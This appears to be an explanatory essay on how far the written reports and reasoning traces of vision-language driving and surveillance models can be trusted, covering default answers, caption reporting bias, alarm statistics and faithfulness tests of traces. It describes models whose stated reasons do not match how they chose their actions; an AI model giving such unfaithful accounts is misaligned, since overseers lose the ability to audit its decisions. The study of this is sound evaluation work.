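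One model, LLaVA-Rad, kept the same answer in 98.5% of cases under every rewording of the question and also without the X-ray, so its consistency doesn't show that it is reliable. Its accuracy was 82.6%, barely above the score for always answering "yes". An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the X-ray had no influence, since the model's confidence did shift without it. Still, on a second collection with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, 65% of the model's answers stayed the same under every rewording and without the X-ray.

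In another of the models, the default depended on how common the finding was. 80% of its answers about an enlarged heart, a common finding, were consistent and unchanged without the X-ray, compared with none of its answers about infiltrates (cloudy areas in the lung). Training one model family to answer more consistently strengthened the default, raising the share of such answers from 9% to 61% on PadChest. *PSF-Med* (2026) adds that models which attend to the relevant part of an X-ray may be more sensitive to rewording.

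A model that answers "yes" by default when asked about disease errs toward false alarms. But some of the answers that ignored the image were "no", so these models were not agreeing with every question.

### What people leave out of captions

Models also learn defaults from the captions they are trained on. People tend to leave out what is obvious and mention what is remarkable, which researchers call reporting bias. In written English, "people murder" is more common than "people breathe", although everybody breathes and very few people murder. A model that learned the frequency of events from text alone would wrongly rank murder as more common than breathing.

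*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains the habit with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. For example, someone who posts a photograph from a stadium writes "at the game today!" without counting the spectators, and people don't caption a picture of a dog and a cat with "there are no parrots".

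They measured the result in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images from the web. They searched the captions for words that express position, number, negation or time, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described something visible. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions say where one thing is in relation to another, 0.1% say what is absent, 0.2% say what comes before or after, and 1.7% give a number. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%.

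Many of the earlier tests depended on facts of this kind, such as a missing leg, a ball that has not touched the dominoes, or a worker who is far from the machine. These facts are also hard to learn from a few examples, because their appearance changes with the situation. A model that has learned "black" from shoes can apply it to a horse, but the moment before a football match looks nothing like the moment before an exam, and a safe distance from a crane looks different from a safe distance from a forklift.

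Reporting bias in the training text could cause both missed dangers and false alarms. People have little reason to write "a worker at a safe distance from an excavator". They write about the building work if nothing happens, or about the accident if the machine hits somebody. A model trained on such text might leave danger out of a general description because most captions do. Asked directly about danger, it might answer "hazard" because texts that discuss danger to a worker beside an excavator mostly describe a real hazard. Neither Kamath and colleagues nor Zhou tested this explanation, which would require searching the training text for descriptions of safe and dangerous work.

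More data of the same kind is unlikely to remove the bias. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that neither larger models nor more training data improved results on questions about position or time. Stronger models had largely solved the questions about position by 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 98.5%, but negation remained difficult. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1, chose the correct caption 65% of the time, compared with 100% for people and 25% for guessing. This weakness matters when a guard rail is missing, because the report has to say that something is absent.

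People supply the missing facts when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the usual instructions for such work, 2 captions mentioned what was absent and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking only for longer captions had no such effect.

It is less certain whether better captions would fix the models. Kamath and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 further on examples of which 39% involved counting, and its counting accuracy reached 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The extra training was short, and captions written to include facts such as counts from the start might improve accuracy more.

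### Rewording the first premise

Premise 1 says that reports lean toward the expectation when image and expectation conflict. That holds for many of these results only if "expectation" means neither the most frequent event nor the harmless one. Most workers near excavators in Zhou's source photographs were following the rule, yet the models expected a hazard. A more accurate version would be:

1. When the evidence in an image is weak or conflicts with a model's default answer, reports lean toward the default. The default depends on what the model recognises in the scene, on the question, and on what people write about such scenes, and it can be an alarm.

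With this version, it no longer follows that every system's errors are concentrated in hazardous scenes. That happens only when the default is "nothing unusual", as it was for the surveillance clips under general instructions. When the default is an alarm, the errors are concentrated in harmless scenes. Qwen, for example, misjudged 74% of the scenes with a worker far from the excavator, compared with about 15% of those with a worker near it.

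The new wording could also make the premise impossible to disprove, because after any error somebody could say that the default must have pointed that way. To avoid this, a tester has to measure the default separately and predict the errors from it. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured it by removing the image, and Zhou by removing the worker.

The same method would work for the broken-down car. A tester could show a driving model an empty lane, then a moving car in that lane, then a stationary one, and record the probability of "following the vehicle ahead" each time. If adding a car raised that probability far more than making the car stationary lowered it, the model would be defaulting to descriptions of moving traffic. If even the model's internal state did not distinguish the moving car from the stationary one, the fault would lie in its perception of motion.

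## What an overseer can conclude from a report

An overseer rarely has the matched scenes needed to measure a model's default. Usually they have only the model's report, which is most often "nothing unusual". The conclusion this report supports depends on how it is used. A remote operator may rely on it as an alarm, an investigator may read it as a record after an incident, and a developer or regulator may count it as evidence that a system is safe.

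### Reports as an alarm

The most damaging error an alarm can make is a miss, because nobody then looks at the camera. The reporter in the earlier example correctly reported 40% of the 100 hazardous scenes and 99.5% of the 99,900 ordinary ones, so it raised about 540 alarms. A person who reviewed only those alarms would see 40 hazards and about 500 harmless scenes, and nobody would see the other 60 hazards.

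The same figures give the chance that "nothing unusual" hides a hazard:

P(H | "nothing unusual") = (1 − r)π / [(1 − r)π + s(1 − π)]

Here π is the share of scenes that are hazardous, r is the reporter's recall and s is its specificity. With π = 0.001, r = 0.4 and s = 0.995, the chance of a hazard after a report of none is about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,660. The chance before the report was 1 in 1,000, so the report lowers it by only 40%. The operator learns much more from an alarm, even though most alarms are false. About 7% of alarms are real, which is 74 times the rate of hazards in all scenes.

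The table shows what a company could find by checking a random 1,000 of the "ordinary" reports for missed hazards. The first row is the reporter without a camera, which always writes "ordinary", and the reporters in the other rows have a specificity of 99.5%.

| Hazards the reporter finds | Chance that "nothing unusual" hides a hazard | Average number of hazards in the audit | Chance that the audit finds none |
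|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 40% | 1 in 1,660 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 90% | 1 in 9,940 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 1 in 99,400 | 0.01 | 99% |

A reporter that misses 60% of hazards will pass this audit more than half the time, and one with no camera will pass more than a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 60 missed hazards, the company would have to check about 5,000 reports. It would find them faster by checking scenes where the vehicle braked hard or an independent sensor gave a warning, but it would still miss hazards that left neither sign.

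A written report can be more useful alongside another alarm. Cercola and colleagues tested this with Alpamayo 1.5 and a simple detector that read the model's visual representation. The detector flagged 71% of the hazards and 11% of the ordinary cases, while the reasoning trace flagged 55% and 15%. At least one of the two flagged 87% of the hazards, so the trace caught many that the detector had missed. This is the rate expected if the two missed hazards independently (1 − 0.29 × 0.45 = 0.87).

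The combination also wrongly flagged 18% of the ordinary cases. At 1 hazard in 1,000 scenes, adding the trace would catch 16 more hazards per 100,000 scenes and raise about 7,000 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 440 times as bad as a false alarm. When Cercola and colleagues used a stronger detector, adding the trace increased recall by only 0.9 points and the false alarm rate by 16.7 points. The trace gave no distance to the obstacle, so the system still needed the visual representation to work out where to stop.

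Processing time also limits this use. One round of planning in their set-up took 2.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 32 metres. A smaller model built for a vehicle would have to be much faster, and the operator would still need time to read the report.

### Asking about particular hazards

Naming the anomalies to look for raised recall on surveillance clips, so an obvious remedy is to ask the model about specific dangers instead of waiting for it to mention one. Greer and colleagues built a hazard screen for dashcam video this way. It scores every frame against seven categories: animals, pedestrians, airborne or falling objects, debris, low visibility, emergency scenes and construction zones. An eighth, general "hazard" prompt is meant to catch everything else.

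Each added question gives the model another chance to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly answered "yes" to any given question in 1% of ordinary scenes, and the mistakes were independent, asking eight questions would produce at least one false alarm in 7.7% of those scenes, or about 7,700 of the 100,000. Greer and colleagues reduce false alarms by flagging a frame only if it matches a hazard prompt better than a normal one by a set threshold. But they balanced their footage so that about half of the frames were hazardous. A threshold that suits such footage may be far too low on a road where hazards appear in 1 scene in 1,000.

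Specific questions also help only with hazards that the overseer can name in advance. A car that has stopped in its lane fits none of the seven categories well. The general prompt might catch it, but that depends on what the model already associates with the word "hazard", and the specific questions were meant to avoid relying on those associations.

A question about how the vehicle should respond may cover more situations than a question about a particular object. Theodoridis and colleagues point out that rare situations are open-ended, but the behaviours they require, such as emergency braking, are far fewer. An operator's system could ask "is the lane free for the next 30 metres?", which would cover a stalled car, a fallen tree and an object nobody had thought to list. Theodoridis and colleagues did not test such questions. The answer to this one would still be yes if a pedestrian were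 about to step into the lane. Models can also answer direct questions wrongly, as they did when they counted missing legs as present.

### Reports as a record after an incident

After a crash, the investigator already knows that there was a hazard, so a report of "nothing unusual" is evidence about the system rather than the road. The damaging error at this stage is a wrong explanation, because it can lead engineers to repair the wrong part.

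If a vehicle hits the broken-down car and its log contains "following the vehicle ahead", the investigator can conclude that the system wrote a misleading description. This doesn't establish that the system failed to register that the car was stationary, since a model can have correct information and leave it out of its description. The investigator also cannot conclude that the description caused the collision.

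NVIDIA makes stronger claims for the traces of its Alpamayo models. In a developer guide to the 34-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super, it says that the traces help to "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation". When it announced the model's commercial release, NVIDIA said that the outputs make decisions "easier to understand, critique and validate", and that the traces support safety work in line with ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. On *LLM Info*, a summary page about Alpamayo, it describes driving decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". NVIDIA recommended the traces of the earlier Alpamayo 1.5 specifically for explaining decisions in complex, rare scenarios.

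The claim about diagnosis is partly right. If a trace names a pedestrian and the planned path still runs into them, the error probably came after the description. A trace that leaves the pedestrian out is much harder to interpret. Cercola and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of an unsafe plan: the model did not represent the hazard, its path generator could not produce a safe response, or the evidence had too little influence on the path. They needed matched scenes, classifiers trained on the model's internal state, and a correction to the planning process to tell these causes apart. An investigator with only the trace could not have distinguished them.

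The objects named in a trace are its most trustworthy part. Manalu and colleagues erased named objects from the picture in 425 edits across three driving models, and the new traces no longer included them. This suggests that something in the picture usually prompts the object names in these three models' traces, though it does not rule out invented objects, such as the vehicles in SimLingo's descriptions.

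An investigator mainly wants a trace to explain why the vehicle moved, since the vehicle's log already records the movement. Models differ greatly in how closely their paths are related to their text. When AutoVLA's text announced a move to the left, the typical endpoint of its paths was 7 metres from the typical endpoint when the text announced a move to the right. For Alpamayo 1.5, the distance was 1 centimetre. For ORION, another driving model, replacing the decision in the text with a different one moved the path no more than rewording it without changing its meaning. A trace's value as a record must therefore be established separately for each model.

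NVIDIA's labelling method is a further reason for caution. When Alpamayo 2 Super labels recorded clips for training other models, it receives by default the path that the vehicle went on to take, so its labels can have the same problem as other reasoning labels written after the fact. NVIDIA also presents Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models that run in the vehicle, and a good test result for the teacher's traces would not automatically apply to the smaller models' traces.

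Alpamayo 2 Super can draw a box around the object its answer refers to, which makes its reports easier to check. An investigator could see whether "the vehicle ahead" meant the stalled car or another one, but the boxes would not reveal a hazard that the report omits. On an internal NVIDIA test, the model's boxes had an average overlap of 0.71 with the correct ones, compared with 0.17 for Qwen3-VL 32B. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match.

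### A test of whether traces reflect decisions

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Two critical studies of Alpamayo, this one and the one by Cercola and colleagues, each have a co-author at NVIDIA.

Researchers first compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 scenes, from before and after a training stage that rewarded good driving. An annotator judged whether the versions' reasoning traces differed and whether they fitted the scene. The later version often planned a more accurate path even where its trace was unchanged or worse. A developer therefore can't assume that better driving comes with better explanations.

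Next, they trained a planner of their own to write a scene description, a justification and a decision before its path. They then applied five checks:

- the description fits the image
- the justification follows from the description
- the decision follows from the justification
- the path carries out the decision
- the path also fits the justification directly

A trace counts as consistent only if it passes all five:

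F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

Each R is 1 if the trace passes that check and 0 if it fails. The researchers built a critic called Pinocchio to apply the checks during training. It is a small vision-language model trained on labels from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They rewarded the planner for accurate paths and for traces that the critic rated consistent. They trained the planner on US data and tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

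| Training | Average path error | Description fits image | Path fits justification | All five checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 48.0% | 43.2% | 27.7% |
| Reward for path accuracy | 4.17 m | 51.7% | 59.1% | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 76.9% | 64.8% | 57.5% |
| Reward for path accuracy and consistency | 4.32 m | 69.2% | 71.1% | 61.4% |

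Consistency more than doubled compared with imitation alone, and the path error was only about 4% higher than with the reward for path accuracy. But Gemini both supplied the critic's training labels and scored the final traces, so some of the gain may come from matching Gemini's judgments. To test those judgments, four people labelled 100 traces, and Gemini agreed with their majority 87–95% of the time, depending on the question. Even after the best training, nearly 4 in 10 traces failed at least one check, and the scenes were not selected for being hazardous.

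A trace could pass every check and still be unfaithful. Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can write a coherent account while computing the path in some other way. Proving faithfulness would require changing the trace and seeing whether the path changed accordingly, as Manalu and colleagues did.

Their final test is the most relevant to rare hazards. They had Gemini edit 66 of the German scenes to include dangers such as fires, oncoming vehicles in the wrong lane and falling cyclists. Gemini then judged whether the trace and the path each responded appropriately, and whether the path responded for the reason given in the trace.

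| Model | Trace responds | Path responds | Path responds for the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |
| Planner rewarded for path accuracy | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Planner also rewarded for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |

Foutter and colleagues report that consistency training made the planner 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo on the strictest measure. But the difference was five successes to three, which could easily be chance with so few scenes. The fairer comparison is with the planner rewarded only for path accuracy, whose trace responded to the hazard in 11 scenes, compared with 12 for the planner trained for consistency. Consistency training made the parts of a trace agree with one another, but it hardly changed how often the trace mentioned the danger.

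An operator watching both Alpamayo's trace and its planned path would have got an appropriate signal from at least one of them in no more than about 18 of the scenes. None of the models had been trained on generated images, and Foutter and colleagues advise treating these figures as directional rather than as a measure of driving competence.

### Reports as evidence of safety

In a safety evaluation, the damaging error is a missed hazard that nobody counts. In the example, a developer who checks only how well the system handled the hazards it reported leaves out 60 of the 100 hazards. A large archive of "nothing unusual" reports is not evidence of safety unless someone compares the reports with what was in the scenes, because the reporter without a camera would produce the same archive.

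A rule of thumb called the rule of three gives the number of hazards needed for a useful comparison. If a reporter misses a share p of hazards, the chance that it misses none of n independent hazards is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 1%, n is about 300, so a reporter that misses none of 300 hazards has a miss rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. Theodoridis and colleagues used the same rule to check their edited pictures. In 100 randomly chosen views, they found no errors in how nearby objects covered the inserted object, and concluded that fewer than 3% of such views contained an error of this kind.

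If hazards occur in 1 scene in 1,000, a random sample must contain about 300,000 scenes to include 300 hazards. People would have to check every scene, because the system's own reports can't show which hazards it missed. At ten seconds per scene, that would take more than 800 hours. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 475 hazards, or 475,000 scenes. The hazards must also be independent, so 300 frames of the same stalled car count as roughly one hazard.

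Showing that a reporter is bad takes far fewer test hazards than showing that it is good. A reporter that misses 60% of hazards has only a 1% chance of catching five in a row, so a small set of deliberately chosen hazards can expose one as weak as the system in the example.

Collecting or staging 300 hazards avoids searching 300,000 scenes for them. A paired test adds 300 matched harmless scenes, so that a reporter that always warns also fails. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis and colleagues inserted three types of object at four distances into 4,273 recorded scenes, producing 51,276 hazardous ones. Finding that many in random footage, with 1 hazard in 1,000 scenes, would require about 51 million scenes. The edited scenes aren't all independent, though, because each recorded scene appears twelve times and the inserted objects come from only 42 models of people and seven of cars.

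Waiting for natural examples may not work. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes for moments when a moving vehicle was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful of frames. Human drivers usually brake earlier. In ordinary recordings, the presence of a hazard, the vehicle's speed and the driver's behaviour also change together, so a tester can't tell which of them a model is responding to. The two scenes in a matched pair differ only in the hazard. A tester should still run the unaltered scene twice, as Cercola and colleagues did, to see how much the result varies by chance.

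Such tests don't show how well a system reports hazards that nobody thought to include. Suppose 10% of real hazards are of kinds left out of the test, and the system misses all of them. It could pass a test on 300 hazards with a miss rate below 1% and still miss about 11% of hazards on the road.

The results for Alpamayo 1.5 suggest that a model's test performance can depend heavily on which hazards are tested. Its traces mentioned the great majority of pedestrians inserted by Theodoridis and colleagues, but responded appropriately to only about 17% of the fires, wrong-way vehicles and other dangers painted in by Foutter and colleagues. The figures are not strictly comparable because the two studies scored the traces differently, but a developer who had tested only pedestrians would have had no warning of the lower result.

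Random footage includes unlisted hazards in their natural proportions, but too few to measure miss rates well. It is more useful for discovering new kinds of hazard. Incident reports and operators' interventions can also reveal them. Each new kind can then go into the collected set, where a few hundred varied examples would show how often the reporter misses it.

### When reports are worth having

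The researchers disagree more about what reports are for than about the measurements. Manalu and colleagues conclude that plausible reasoning that responds to the image still does not faithfully explain the vehicle's action. Foutter and colleagues accept that current traces often fail, but think developers can train for faithfulness and that trustworthy systems require it. Greer and colleagues think language is most useful for expressing risk, intentions and constraints on behaviour, while other parts of the system determine how far to rely on it.

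Much of the disagreement is about whether a report has to describe what caused a movement. An alarm does not have to, because a correct warning about a pedestrian is useful to an operator who can still act, even if the vehicle plans its path without using the words. But a report can explain a crash only if its words are connected to the vehicle's movement. NVIDIA's claim that traces make decisions auditable depends on that connection, which was weak in tests of Alpamayo 1.5.

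Reports are therefore most useful as a cheap source of warnings and leads. A model that already writes them needs no extra sensor, and anyone can read them without knowing how the model works. They often mention visible people correctly. Training can also correct particular weaknesses, as Kim and colleagues showed for speed.

Reports also help developers search large archives. In its developer guide, NVIDIA suggests using the model's answers to filter clips and draft labels for people to review, and says this can cut labelling from months to days. A false report does limited harm there, because the reviewer sees the footage and can discard the clip. A missed hazard is harder to correct. If a report describes the stalled car as moving traffic, a search for stationary vehicles will not find the clip, and a reviewer may never see it.
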